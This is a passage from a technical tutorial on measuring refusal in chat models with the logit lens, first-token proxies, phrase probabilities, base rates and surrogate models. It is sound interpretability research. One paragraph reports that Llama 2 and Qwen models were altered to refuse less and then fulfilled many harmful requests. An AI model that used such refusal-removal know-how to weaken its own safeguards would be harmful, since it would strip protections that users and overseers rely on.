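The logit lens is usually applied at the last token of the chat template, where the model predicts the first word of the reply. One token later, the model has already received "I" or "Here" as input, so the scores are for the word that follows. We can call the last template token the decision point, although the model doesn't necessarily decide anything there. Arditi and colleagues compared average internal vectors on harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models to find the direction that best controlled refusal in each. In nine models the best direction came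 from the last template token, but in the other four it came from one to four tokens earlier. The information that leads to a refusal can therefore be present before the decision point.

The right position depends on the model's chat template. The Llama 3 template ends with a header that names the assistant, followed by two line breaks. If a script leaves out the line breaks, the model will probably predict them, and "I" will score low whatever the user asked. Even with thinking mode off, Qwen3's template inserts an empty thinking block after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the end of that marker is too early.

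Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, avoid the problem by reading the position just before the first visible token of the answer. They added up the MLP steps over all layers and measured how much more the total favoured refusal words over compliance words on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. With thinking off, this figure was higher at the true start of the answer than at the opening marker, by 11.5 in Qwen3-8B and 18.2 in Qwen3-14B on a natural-log scale.

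The same team ran six models without a chat template, on plain text that ended in "Assistant response:". For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 6.2, compared with 12.3 in an experiment that used the template. The largest contribution came from a layer at 58 percent of the model's depth, whereas with templates it nearly always came from the last layer. A template error can therefore change which layer a refusal seems to come from.

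Checking the top token at the last layer catches most of these errors. At the chosen position, it should be the first token the model writes under greedy decoding. If it is a line break or a template marker, the position is wrong.

### Tokens that look alike

Many tokenizers have one token for a word with a space in front of it and another for the same word without the space. The "I" that opens a reply usually has no space before it, while the "cannot" that follows does. A researcher who looks up the wrong version gets the score of a token that the model almost never writes in that position, and could mistake its near-zero probability for evidence that the model won't refuse.

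Apostrophes cause the same trouble, because the "can't" in a refusal may contain a straight apostrophe or a curly one, and these are different characters that can belong to different tokens. A score for "I can't" should therefore add up the probabilities of both versions. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias tests, a text search for refusal phrases flagged 67 responses in one dataset, and one more once it treated all apostrophes alike. The extra response wasn't a refusal. The effect on a token score could be much larger if the model gives much more probability to the apostrophe that the researcher left out.

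Text searches can ignore capitals and spaces. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), for example, converts responses to lowercase and removes leading spaces before looking for openings such as "sorry" and "i cannot". With the logit lens, however, "Sorry", "sorry" and " Sorry" can each have their own logit, so the researcher has to find every version and add the probabilities.

### One token or a short list

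The simplest refusal proxy is a single token. To find one, *SDialog* averages a model's first-token probabilities over a set of harmful requests and, separately, over a set of harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, "I" stands out clearly. It averaged 0.95 on harmful requests, whereas the top token on harmless requests, "Here", averaged only 0.26.

The drawback is that "I" doesn't itself express a refusal. In the ten refusals that Howard and colleagues show token by token, "sorry" comes third and the word that starts the actual refusal, such as "cannot", comes seventh, as in "I'm sorry, but I cannot". Scores at the seventh position would be more informative about refusal, but they would also reflect the six tokens of apology before it, so they wouldn't show how the model responds to the request alone.

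A short list of tokens can cover more openings. Arditi and colleagues made one by hand for each model family, after looking at how its refusals usually begin. They use only "I" for Gemma and Llama, and both "I" and "As" for Qwen, which sometimes starts with "As an AI". The estimated probability of refusal is the sum over the list $\mathcal{R}$:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}} p_t$$

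Computing the proxy takes one pass through the model, whereas labelling complete responses requires generating them first. Arditi and colleagues also used the proxy to clean their test data, removing harmful prompts on which it was below one half and harmless prompts on which it was above one half. This gives cleaner experiments, but the remaining prompts can't show where the proxy fails.

The cut-off doesn't have to be one half. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) uses the same sum to detect toxic prompts, with "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I" as candidate tokens. It reports that the probability of such an opening can be low and yet differ hugely between toxic and harmless prompts. In one test it used only "Sorry" and set the cut-off at the median over 200 examples. A median puts about half the examples on each side, so this cut-off suits a test set in which about half the prompts are toxic but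 would be far too low for ordinary traffic.

Adding words to the list catches more refusals but also more ordinary answers. "No" opens many correct replies to yes-or-no questions, and "As" could begin "As requested, here is your review". Some additions change nothing because their first token is already on the list. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) gives "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" as examples of entries, but in most vocabularies both start with the token "I", so they can't be distinguished at the first position.

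### Scoring a whole phrase

To separate "I can't" from "I'd be happy to", one has to score more than one token. The probability of a phrase is a product of token probabilities, like that of a complete response:

$$P(\text{“I can't”}\mid x) = p(\text{I}\mid x)\; p(\text{can}\mid x,\text{I})\; p(\text{'t}\mid x,\text{I can})$$

Suppose that, after the café owner's request, the model gives "I" a probability of 70.5 percent, "can" 60 percent after "I", and "'t" 95 percent after "I can". Multiplying these gives "I can't" a probability of about 40 percent. The researcher can get these figures without sampling by giving the model the prompt followed by the phrase and reading off the probability of each token.

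*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up such products over a fixed list of openings, including "No,", "I cannot" and "It is not ethical". The total is the probability that the reply begins with one of these openings, as long as none of them begins with another. If the list had both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to", every reply that began with the longer one would count twice.

Phrase probabilities can be extremely small even when the model refuses. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" as a proxy for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and fits a regression that predicts this value from the model's internal features. On one set of harmful prompts, which the model refused more often than not, the predicted value that best separated refusals from other responses was −27.95, a probability of less than one in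 a trillion. Such a value may help to rank prompts, but it is useless as an estimate of how likely a refusal is. For their training experiments, Habibi and colleagues also put "I can't provide this." in front of every example refusal so that the wording would match the proxy. Refusals from other sources won't match it as closely.

Long phrases are at a disadvantage too. "I'm sorry, but I can't help" can never be more probable than "I'm sorry", because every reply that starts with the longer phrase also starts with the shorter one. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) corrects for length by dividing the log-probability of each phrase $y$ by its number of tokens $|y|$ and keeping the best result:

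$$\mathrm{SLL}(x) = \max_{y}\frac{\log P(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

The correction averages a phrase's log-probability over its tokens, so that phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "Samahani", Swahili for "sorry", can be compared across languages and tokenizers. But it can overcorrect for length. For example, if a one-token refusal has a probability of 30 percent, and a four-token refusal has a first token with a probability of 30 percent and three more that are certain to follow, the model is equally likely to write either. Yet the first scores −1.20 and the second −0.30, so the corrected score isn't the probability of a refusal.

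### Learning the words from the model's responses

Instead of guessing how a model refuses, a researcher can collect its responses and count the words. Weng and colleagues did this for three models. They took responses to a separate set of prompts, divided them into refusals and compliant answers, and noted which tokens appeared among the first eight of each response. For each token $v$ they then calculated

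$$s(v) = \log\frac{n_R + 0.5}{N_R - n_R + 0.5} - \log\frac{n_C + 0.5}{N_C - n_C + 0.5}$$

Here $N_R$ is the number of refusals and $n_R$ is the number that contain the token. $N_C$ and $n_C$ are the same counts for compliant answers. A positive score marks a token that is more typical of refusals. The 0.5 prevents division by zero when a token appears in all the responses of a group or in none.

Llama-3.1-8B produced 81 refusals and 208 compliant answers. If "I" appeared in 78 of the refusals and 10 of the answers (invented counts), its score would be about 6.0. A token that appeared in only four refusals and no answers would still score about 3.2, on very little evidence. Weng and colleagues therefore kept only tokens that appeared at least five times.

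They also used the bootstrap to check that each token's score didn't depend on a few unusual responses. The bootstrap draws new samples from the collected responses, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score on each sample. They kept a token only if its score pointed in the same direction in at least 95 percent of 2,000 samples. They ranked the remaining tokens by median score and made one set from the top three and another from the top eight. In the table, ␣ marks a space before the word.

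| Model | Top three refusal tokens | Some of the next five | Top three compliance tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | "'t", "I", "␣can" | "␣request", "␣assist", "␣help" | "␣of", "The", "Here" |
| Qwen3-8B | "I", "␣cannot", "␣instructions" | "'m", "␣unable", "␣illegal" | "Here", "␣are", "␣the" |
| Qwen3-14B | "I", "␣or", "'m" | "␣unable", "␣cannot", "␣assist" | "␣of", "Here", "␣are" |

The lists differ even between two sizes of Qwen3, and some entries are odd. The word "or" is presumably included because refusals often name what they won't provide, as in "instructions or advice". A bigger problem is that the words come from the first eight tokens of a reply, while a reading at the decision point predicts only the first. No reply begins with "'t", for example, so in the model's final scores, the top three for Llama mostly compare "I" with "The" and "Here". The other tokens might matter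 more in the middle layers, where a lens can pick up words that the model writes later.

Weng and colleagues repeated their measurements on the three models with four sets of words: the fixed set from their main experiments, "I" alone (following Arditi and colleagues), and the two learned sets, the top three and the top eight. The MLP steps favoured refusal words more than the attention steps did in every combination of model and word set except Qwen3-8B with the top eight. The size of the effect was less stable. For Qwen3-8B, the MLP figure was 16.7 with the fixed set, 15.4 with both "I" alone and the top three, and 7.2 with the top eight. A comparison between parts of a model may therefore hold across word lists, but the figures can only be interpreted alongside the list that produced them.

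### A refusal token added in training

Another approach is to teach the model a token used only to announce a refusal. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B on responses that began with a "refuse" token if they were refusals and a "respond" token otherwise. The trained model predicts one of the two before every reply, and the softmax gives the probability of each. The software writes the "refuse" token whenever its probability exceeds a threshold the user sets.

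In one example from Jain and colleagues, the model is asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, it outputs the "refuse" token first, followed by an explanation that H.G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, it outputs "respond" first, followed by the claim that Orwell wrote it in 1952. The first kind of answer counts as a refusal here, but in the café owner's case it would count as pushback on the premise. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal tokens, each for a different reason, such as safety or an incomplete question, so that a developer could adjust each one separately.

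With the token, no one has to guess which words signal refusal. Jain and colleagues warn that a refusal may not follow it, and they had a judge model label the complete responses. They also acknowledge that the token's probability may not be well calibrated, so they tried a range of thresholds. The main obstacle to using the method to understand an existing model is that it requires more training. The scores would then describe the newly trained model, which may refuse different requests from the original.

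### How selective "I" is

A proxy for refusal should begin most refusals and few other responses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* checked this on 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions came from a multiple-choice test, but for this check the models answered them in their own words. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question ten times, and Qwen3-8B answered each eight times.

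| Model | Proxy | Refusals that open with it | Other responses that open with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I" | 99.5% of 3,713 | 1.7% of 32,967 |
| Qwen3-8B | "I" or "As" | 94.4% of 375 | 0.8% of 28,969 |

The 99.5 percent is partly a result of how the study labelled refusals. It counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I can't", and refusals with these phrases tend to start with "I". Phrase searches tend to miss deflections, so deflections would hardly have lowered the score. The responses also aren't independent, since a question that Llama refused all ten times adds ten refusals to the total.

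The low rate among other responses is partly due to the questions. Llama's ordinary answers most often began with "The" (31.2 percent) or "To" (28.2 percent), as expected for replies to factual questions. Requests for personal advice, or for a café review written as a customer, would produce many more answers that start with "I".

### When refusals are rare

The table gives the share of refusals that open with "I". Someone who sees an "I" needs the reverse, the share of responses opening with "I" that are refusals. This also depends on how common refusals are. If $r$ is the share of all responses that refuse, $s$ the share of refusals that open with the proxy and $f$ the share of other responses that do, then

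$$P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{proxy}) = \frac{r\,s}{r\,s + (1-r)\,f}$$

In the Llama sample, 99.5 percent of the 3,713 refusals open with "I" (about 3,694), as do 1.7 percent of the 32,967 other responses (about 560). About 87 percent of the responses that open with "I" are therefore refusals. That share depends on how common refusals are, and in this sample of hazardous questions about one response in ten was a refusal. If only 1 percent were refusals, as might happen in an assistant for everyday tasks, 10,000 responses would, at the same rates, include about 100 refusals that open with "I" and about 168 other responses that do. Only about 37 percent of the responses that open with "I" would then be refusals.

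| Share of all responses that refuse | Llama-3.1-8B: "I" means a refusal | Qwen3-8B: "I" or "As" means a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 87% | 93% |
| 1% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 11% |

Every row uses the same proxy. In the actual sample, Qwen3-8B refused about 1.3 percent of the time, and about 60 percent of the responses flagged by the proxy were refusals. The calculation also assumes that $s$ and $f$ stay the same when the requests change, which is optimistic. If 10 percent of ordinary answers opened with "I" instead of 1.7 percent, then at a refusal rate of 1 percent, only 9 percent of responses opening with "I" would be refusals.

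### Validating the proxy for each use

Even if a proxy works in one setting, researchers have to validate it again for every new model, language, system prompt and mix of requests. For example, the phrase search in *Refusal Is Not Scored* found 67 matches, and all 63 that were real refusals came from Llama 3.1. The search flagged only one response each from Gemma 3 and Mistral, and both were ordinary answers. A new language also requires a new list of words, since a list of English openings would miss a refusal that starts with "Samahani".

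The system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, can change both the wording and the number of refusals. If the café's assistant has instructions to greet every customer, its refusals may open with "Hi". Arditi and colleagues altered Llama 2 7B to make it refuse less. Across 12 system prompts, the altered model fulfilled 30 percent of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points. A version of Qwen 7B altered in the same way averaged 76.7 percent, with a standard deviation of only 5.9 points. An "I" from the Llama model could therefore mean quite different things under different system prompts.

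To validate a proxy, a researcher collects responses from the exact setup under study, labels them in full, and recalculates $r$, $s$ and $f$. The prompts used to choose the words shouldn't be used to test them. Weng and colleagues compared the two sets of prompts after standardizing capitalization and spacing, and removed every overlap, which left 292 of about 400 responses for each model. At a refusal rate of 1 percent, finding 100 refusals takes about 10,000 responses, so it may be quicker to measure $s$ on requests that the model often refuses and estimate $r$ and $f$ from ordinary traffic. This only works if the model words its refusals the same way on both kinds of request.

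## Turning the scores into a display of confidence

After choosing a lens, a position and a list of refusal words, a researcher still has tens of thousands of scores at every layer. To display them, the researcher has to reduce them to one number per layer or position. The usual choices are the logit, the probability, the log-odds, the rank and the entropy. The same scores can look like a firm refusal on one measure and about even odds on another.

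### Five measures of the same scores

Suppose a model has only three possible first tokens and gives "I" a logit of 12, "Here" 11 and "The" 10. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Log-odds set the probability of the refusal words against that of all other tokens. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of their refusal tokens to get $P_{\text{refusal}}$ and then compute

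$$\text{refusal score} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1-P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

with the natural logarithm. A score of zero means that a refusal word is exactly as likely as everything else together. If "I" is the only refusal word, the score in this example is 0.69.

The rank is a token's place when all tokens are sorted by score, so "I" has rank 1. Entropy describes the whole distribution instead of one token:

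$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one token has all the probability. With three tokens, its maximum is 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely. The table shows how the measures respond to two changes.

| Measure | Original scores | 5 added to every logit | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "I" | 12 | 17 | 6 (after dividing by 2) |
| Probability of "I" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
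| Log-odds of "I" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Rank of "I" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy | 1.20 bits | 1.20 bits | 1.47 bits |

Adding 5 to every logit changes only the first row. If the logit of "I" rises from layer to layer in a plot, it may therefore be only because all the logits are rising.

Probability is easier to interpret, but it squeezes together values close to 0 or 1. On an ordinary axis, probabilities of 0.001 percent and 0.1 percent both look like zero, although the second is a hundred times the first. That would hide the kind of gap that *Toxicity Detection for Free* found between toxic and harmless prompts. Log-odds separate the two values, at −11.5 and −6.9, which is why Arditi and colleagues chose them. But log-odds can also show a large gap where the practical difference is small, since a model with either value would almost never open with a refusal word.

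Log-odds also depend on which words the refusal words are compared with. Weng and colleagues compare eight refusal tokens, including "I", "Sorry" and "unable", with eight compliance tokens, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step", and leave out the rest of the vocabulary. In the example, comparing "I" with "Here" alone gives 1 instead of 0.69. The difference can be much larger in a real vocabulary. If "I" has a probability of 2 percent and "Here" 0.1 percent, the log-odds of "I" are 3.0 against "Here" alone, but −3.9 against all other tokens. The first figure looks like a refusal even though 98 percent of replies would start with some other word.

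A token's rank doesn't show how far it is ahead of or behind the others. At temperature 2, "I" stays in first place while its log-odds fall almost to zero. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether a model's internals reveal wrong answers, includes rank among its measures because rank is a more direct guide to which token the software will pick. This is most true under greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token. A token can also climb from rank 10,000 to rank 10 while its probability stays below 1 percent.

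Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens have the probability, so it would still be 1.20 bits if "I" and "Here" swapped scores. It can therefore supplement a refusal score but can't replace one.

### Curves and heatmaps

The simplest display is a curve that follows one token through the layers at a single position. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, for example, plots the tuned lens's probability for the refusal proxy this way. The curve's shape depends on the measure, as these invented values show.

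| Layer | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "I" | −9 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Probability of "I" | 0.01% | 0.25% | 4.7% | 50% | 95% |

The log-odds rise by the same amount at every step, but the probability appears almost flat until about layer 20 and then rises sharply. Someone who saw only the probability might conclude that the decision happened between layers 20 and 24, even though those layers added no more to the log-odds than the earlier ones did.

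Averaging over prompts can make a sudden change look gradual. If the probability of "I" jumps from 0 to 100 percent at layer 15 on one prompt, at layer 16 on another, and so on up to layer 24, the average over the ten prompts rises by 10 points per layer. None of the individual curves looks like that, so it helps to draw a few of them behind the average.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual heatmap as a grid of layers and token positions. Each cell contains the top token, and its colour represents a probability, a rank or an entropy. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) automates these heatmaps for newer open models. Because each cell names only the top token, a "Sorry" in second place with 45 percent probability does not appear.

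Heatmaps that include the user's message are easy to misread because a language model predicts the next token at every position, even inside the prompt, where the next token is already given. If the café owner had begun with "I'm sorry to bother you", the cells at "I'm" might well contain "sorry", but that would be a prediction of the owner's apology, not the model's.

Lincroft and colleagues found that these displays were hard for newcomers when they taught the logit lens to 13 philosophy graduate students. Ten had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and participants were confused that the model predicts a token at every position. One student gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of word pairs that ended in "actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student found this interesting but didn't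 know how to draw a general conclusion from it. It is similarly hard to draw a general conclusion about refusal from a striking word in one cell of a heatmap.

### Checks to run first

Comparing the last layer's top token with the model's output usually exposes a wrong position, but the probabilities have to match too. If they don't, the script has an error or the software changes the scores after the model computes them. A common error is to normalise twice, because some libraries return the last vector with the final normalisation already applied. Temperature can also cause a mismatch, since a lens normally uses a temperature of 1 and the chat software may not.

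Harmless prompts belong in the same display, on the same colour scale. Plotting software often fits the scale to each picture's data, so the highest value in each picture gets the brightest colour. *SDialog* found that Llama 3 8B gives its top first token a far higher probability on harmful requests than on harmless ones, but two heatmaps with separate scales would make those probabilities look equally high.

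It also helps to compare prompts by whether the model refused or answered. *First Token Matters* (2026) did this for harmful requests to a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. The study used the logit lens to track the ranks of the refusal words "I" and "Sorry" and of affirmative words such as "Okay" and "Alright". In the deep layers, the affirmative words rose towards the top of the ranking and the refusal words fell, both for requests the model eventually refused and for those it answered. If the study had plotted only the refused requests, this pattern would have looked specific to refusal.

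Weng and colleagues also compared their refusal and compliance lists with 16 sets of control words of the same size. They drew eight sets at random. For the other eight, they chose tokens whose unembedding vectors were about as long as those of the original words, since a longer vector can produce larger scores whatever the token means. They then divided the result for the real lists by the median result for the controls, so a ratio near 1 would mean that the real lists gave about the same result as the controls. They applied this check to what the attention and MLP steps add, but one can also apply it to a curve from a lens.

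### Seventeen refusals by Qwen2.5-7B

The logit-lens reading of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by Howard and colleagues shows how much depends on how a display is built. They took 17 responses to harmful requests, all of which open with "I'm sorry, but I", and recorded where "sorry" ranked in each of the model's 28 layers, which they call blocks. It ranked first in none of the responses at block 18, in 14 by block 22 and in all 17 by block 23. The word that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot", ranked first in none at block 18, in 10 at block 22 and in 15 at the last block.

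The last figure is odd because the responses came from greedy decoding, so every word in them should rank first at the last block. "Sorry" passes this last-layer check in all 17 cases, but the refusing word fails it in two. A repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text, may explain the failures. The team's sampling settings for this model include one, and the lens shows the scores before that penalty is applied.

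Howard and colleagues picked the words to track from refusals that the model had already written. Any word in a greedy response has to rank first by the last layer, unless something alters the scores afterwards. "Sorry" therefore ranks first in all 17 responses because of how they chose the responses. The display adds only the depth at which this happens, and only for refusals with this wording. Of the model's 91 greedy refusals on harmful prompts from the same benchmark, 87 begin this way.

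The reading also comes from partway through the reply. When the model predicts "sorry", its input already includes "I'm" as the start of its answer, and few words are likely to follow. A fair comparison would include harmless requests whose replies start with "I'm happy to help", read at the same position. It would show the layer at which "sorry" starts to rank higher for refused requests and "happy" for harmless ones.

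Words already in a reply can produce signs of refusal by themselves. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this effect in models that process both images and text. They describe a model that answers a question about trading bitcoin even though its instructions forbid the subject. To get a strong internal signal of refusal anyway, they add an opening such as "Sorry," after the question and record the model's internal vectors there. So a reading from inside a reply may partly reflect the text before it rather than what the model would have done by itself.

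Howard and colleagues say that their reading doesn't locate a causal decision, and another of their results suggests that the refusal was predictable well before the word "sorry". They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the vector at the last token of the prompt, whether the greedy response would refuse. Its AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 in all seven models they tested. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In Qwen2.5-7B the classifier used the vector from layer 22, which is about the depth where "sorry" becomes the leading token, but it took that vector from a position before the start of the reply.

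### Does early commitment mean greater confidence?

In some of the 17 refusals "sorry" led from block 22, and in others only from block 23. It is tempting to regard the earlier ones as more confident. The measure behind this idea is commitment depth, the first layer from which the top token stays the same until the end. If $\hat{y}^{(k)}$ is the top token at layer $k$ and $L$ the last layer, then

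$$d = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}^{(k)} = \hat{y}^{(L)} \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\}$$

If the top tokens of a ten-layer model were "the" up to layer 5, "I" at layer 6, "Here" at layer 7 and "I" from layer 8 on, the commitment depth would be 8. Layer 6 doesn't count because "I" loses the lead at layer 7. The measure is based only on which token ranks first, so a lead of 34 percent to 33 counts as much as one of 95 to 2. A tuned lens, which is trained to match the final output, will tend to find an earlier commitment than the logit lens in the same model.

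Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested whether uncertainty delays commitment. They had five open models answer multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets and used a tuned lens to track the answer letters through the layers. They treated wrong answers as the more uncertain ones, so if uncertainty delays commitment, wrong answers should have a greater commitment depth.

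Wrong answers did tend to settle later than right ones, but only slightly. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was nearly always positive but mostly below 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 means that one quantity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the other. Even within one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.48 on a set of science questions and −0.17 on a set of yes-or-no questions, where wrong answers settled earlier than right ones. In two of the five models, the delay was significantly larger on the datasets where the model did better, so the link might be stronger in more capable models, but the evidence for this is thin.

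On average, the probability of the chosen letter rose sharply at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, but it levelled off lower for wrong ones. The final probability was therefore a better sign of a wrong answer than the layer where the rise occurred, and one can read it from the model's output without any lens.

The study is a limited guide to refusals. It included none, and wrong answers aren't always uncertain, since a model can give a wrong answer a high probability. Kim and colleagues also applied the softmax only to the answer letters. In the three-token example, leaving out "The" would raise "I" from 0.67 to 0.73. The effect can be far greater with a full vocabulary, since letters that together hold 1 percent of the probability would still add up to 100 percent in such a plot. Even so, nothing in these results supports calling a refusal more confident because its first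 word became the most probable token a layer earlier.

Combining several measures from the layers can do better. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on measures from every layer, including the entropy and the chosen token's rank and log-probability. Its accuracy at predicting whether Qwen 2.5 7B had answered a trivia question correctly was 75 percent, compared with 57 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. For Llama 3 8B the figures were 78 and 70 percent, and asking the model how sure it was of its answer did just as well, at 79 percent. A similar classifier for refusals would need a large set of labelled responses to learn from, and it would predict the label rather than identify a layer where the model became confident.

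### Working with output scores only

If a model's internal vectors are private, the display has to rely on its output. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for auditing language models, lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the output probabilities, through their programming interfaces. Availability also depends on the model. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither gives users any log-probabilities.

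Chlenski and colleagues explain which measures survive. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a constant $C$ that depends on the whole vocabulary:

$$\log P(t) = z_t - C, \qquad \log P(t) - \log P(s) = z_t - z_s$$

An outsider who sees only a few top tokens can't work out $C$ and so can't recover the logits. But subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels $C$ and gives the log-odds between the two tokens. The outsider can also compute the log-odds of the refusal words against all other tokens, because this requires only the refusal words' probabilities.

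When a refusal word isn't among the tokens that the interface returns, the display should show an upper limit for its probability, because the exact value is unknown. If the least likely token on the list has a probability of 0.2 percent, an unlisted "Sorry" can't have more than that. Plotting it as zero would be wrong, and impossible in log-odds, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Several tools colour a finished reply by its output scores. *LogitScope* (2026) can colour each token by probability or entropy, and clicking a token shows the alternatives. *LLM-FACETS* sorts probabilities into five bands, from "very low" below 0.2 to "very high" at 0.8 and above. The "I" in the three-token example would be labelled "high" at 0.67 and "medium" at 0.51, so changing the temperature alone could change its label. Each token is also labelled separately. If a model gives "I" and "Sorry" 45 percent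 each, whichever it writes is labelled "medium", even though the model is 90 percent likely to open with one of them.

A researcher can also use output scores alone to test which parts of a request affect the opening word, by deleting some of the request and measuring how far the log-odds move. If "I" has log-odds of 0.69 after the café owner's request, and −3 once the words "as if from a customer" are deleted, those words account for most of the lead "I" had. The test doesn't show what happens in the layers in between.

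A model's internal vectors may hold information about its choice that doesn't reach the output scores. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examined when Gemma 3 27B answers a question and when it abstains. A classifier that read the internal vectors distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.95. Confidence signals available from outside the model, such as its stated confidence and a measure based on log-probabilities, reached 0.65. The internal vectors were much less informative about whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.64. Abstaining for lack of knowledge isn't the same as refusing a harmful request, but the gap between 0.95 and 0.65 suggests that weak output scores don't prove the model was undecided.

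When a model returns only text, the researcher can send the same request many times and count the opening words. If 67 of 100 replies start with "I", the estimated probability is 67 percent, with a standard error of about 5 points. A sample of 100 is too small to measure rare openings. If none of the replies starts with "Sorry", the probability of that opening could still be as high as about 3 percent. The counts also apply only to the temperature and other settings that the provider uses, which the researcher may not know. Once the researcher has collected 100 replies, it makes more sense to label each full reply than to count opening words.

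### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

Another option is to study an open model and assume that the closed one works the same way. Chlenski and colleagues tested this assumption with 11 models, including open Llama and Qwen models and the closed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the main test, the models read a passage and answered a yes-or-no question about it. For each pair of models, the team compared the log-odds of yes versus no. They then removed one sentence at a time and compared how much the log-odds changed, which shows whether the two models rely on the same parts of the text.

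The researchers measured agreement with $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. Between open and closed models, the median was 0.669 for the answers but only 0.404 for the effects of removing sentences. Measurement noise can't explain the lower figure, since repeated measurements of the effects agreed at 0.913 or better. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, the median over all pairs of models fell from 0.451 to 0.168. An open model may therefore give the same answer as a closed one for different reasons.

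Even the agreement on answers is weaker than it seems. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, $r^2$ was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 among questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 among those where it was "false". Much of the overall agreement came from both models telling the two groups apart. Something similar could easily happen with refusals. Two models that refuse to help with bombs and agree to write birthday poems would agree well on a mixed set of requests, even if they disagreed about every borderline case like the café review.

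The team also tested Qwen 2.5 14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o on individual questions. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, the two models had the same most influential sentence in 82 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent expected by chance and 63 percent from picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the remaining questions, Qwen matched GPT-4o in 47 percent of cases. The size of Qwen's log-odds did not help the team tell when to trust it, and the same was true for all 12 pairs of models they checked. A confident reading from an open model therefore does not indicate that the reading applies to the closed one.

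Readings from the middle layers are even harder to transfer between models. The team compared open models layer by layer with the logit lens and found that their log-odds agreed poorly in the early layers and began to match only about halfway through. This comparison is impossible with a closed model.

All of these tests used questions with a fixed set of answers, and none involved refusals. Developers choose what their models refuse and train them on different examples, so a stand-in could well do worse on refusals. If the closed model returns log-probabilities, a researcher can check this by comparing the two models' refusal scores on the same requests, including many borderline ones, and then deleting phrases from the requests to see whether both scores change together. The researcher may have to use different refusal words for each model, since one might start with "I" and the other with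 "Sorry". If the closed model returns only text, the researcher can only compare how often each model refuses.

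## Checking the scores against complete responses

To find out how well a refusal score predicts refusal, a researcher has to compare it with the labels of complete replies.

### Why a first-token score isn't a probability of refusal

Every complete reply has exactly one first token, so we can sort all possible refusals by how they begin and add up the groups:

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid x)=\sum_{t}P(t\mid x)\,P(\text{refusal}\mid x,t)$$

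Here $t$ runs over every possible first token of the reply to the prompt $x$. The softmax at the decision point gives the first factor. The second factor is the share of replies beginning with $t$ that go on to refuse. It depends on everything the model writes after $t$, so it can't be computed from the first-token scores.

Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of its reply to each of two prompts, and that 10 percent of replies with any other opening are refusals. The first prompt asks for a forged prescription, and 90 percent of the replies that start with "I" are refusals. The second is the café owner's request for a fake review, where only 30 percent of them are.

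$$\text{prescription: } 0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58 \qquad \text{review: } 0.6\times0.3+0.4\times0.1=0.22$$

Both prompts have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Changes in the score are just as ambiguous. If the probability of "I" rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the probability of refusal rises by 0.08 on the first prompt and by 0.02 on the second.

Anyone who treats the summed probability of a word list $\mathcal{R}$ as the probability of refusal is setting the second factor to 1 for every word on the list and to 0 for every other word. The resulting error is

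$$\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}}P(t\mid x)-P(\text{refusal}\mid x)=\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}}P(t\mid x)\big(1-P(\text{refusal}\mid x,t)\big)-\sum_{t\notin\mathcal{R}}P(t\mid x)\,P(\text{refusal}\mid x,t)$$

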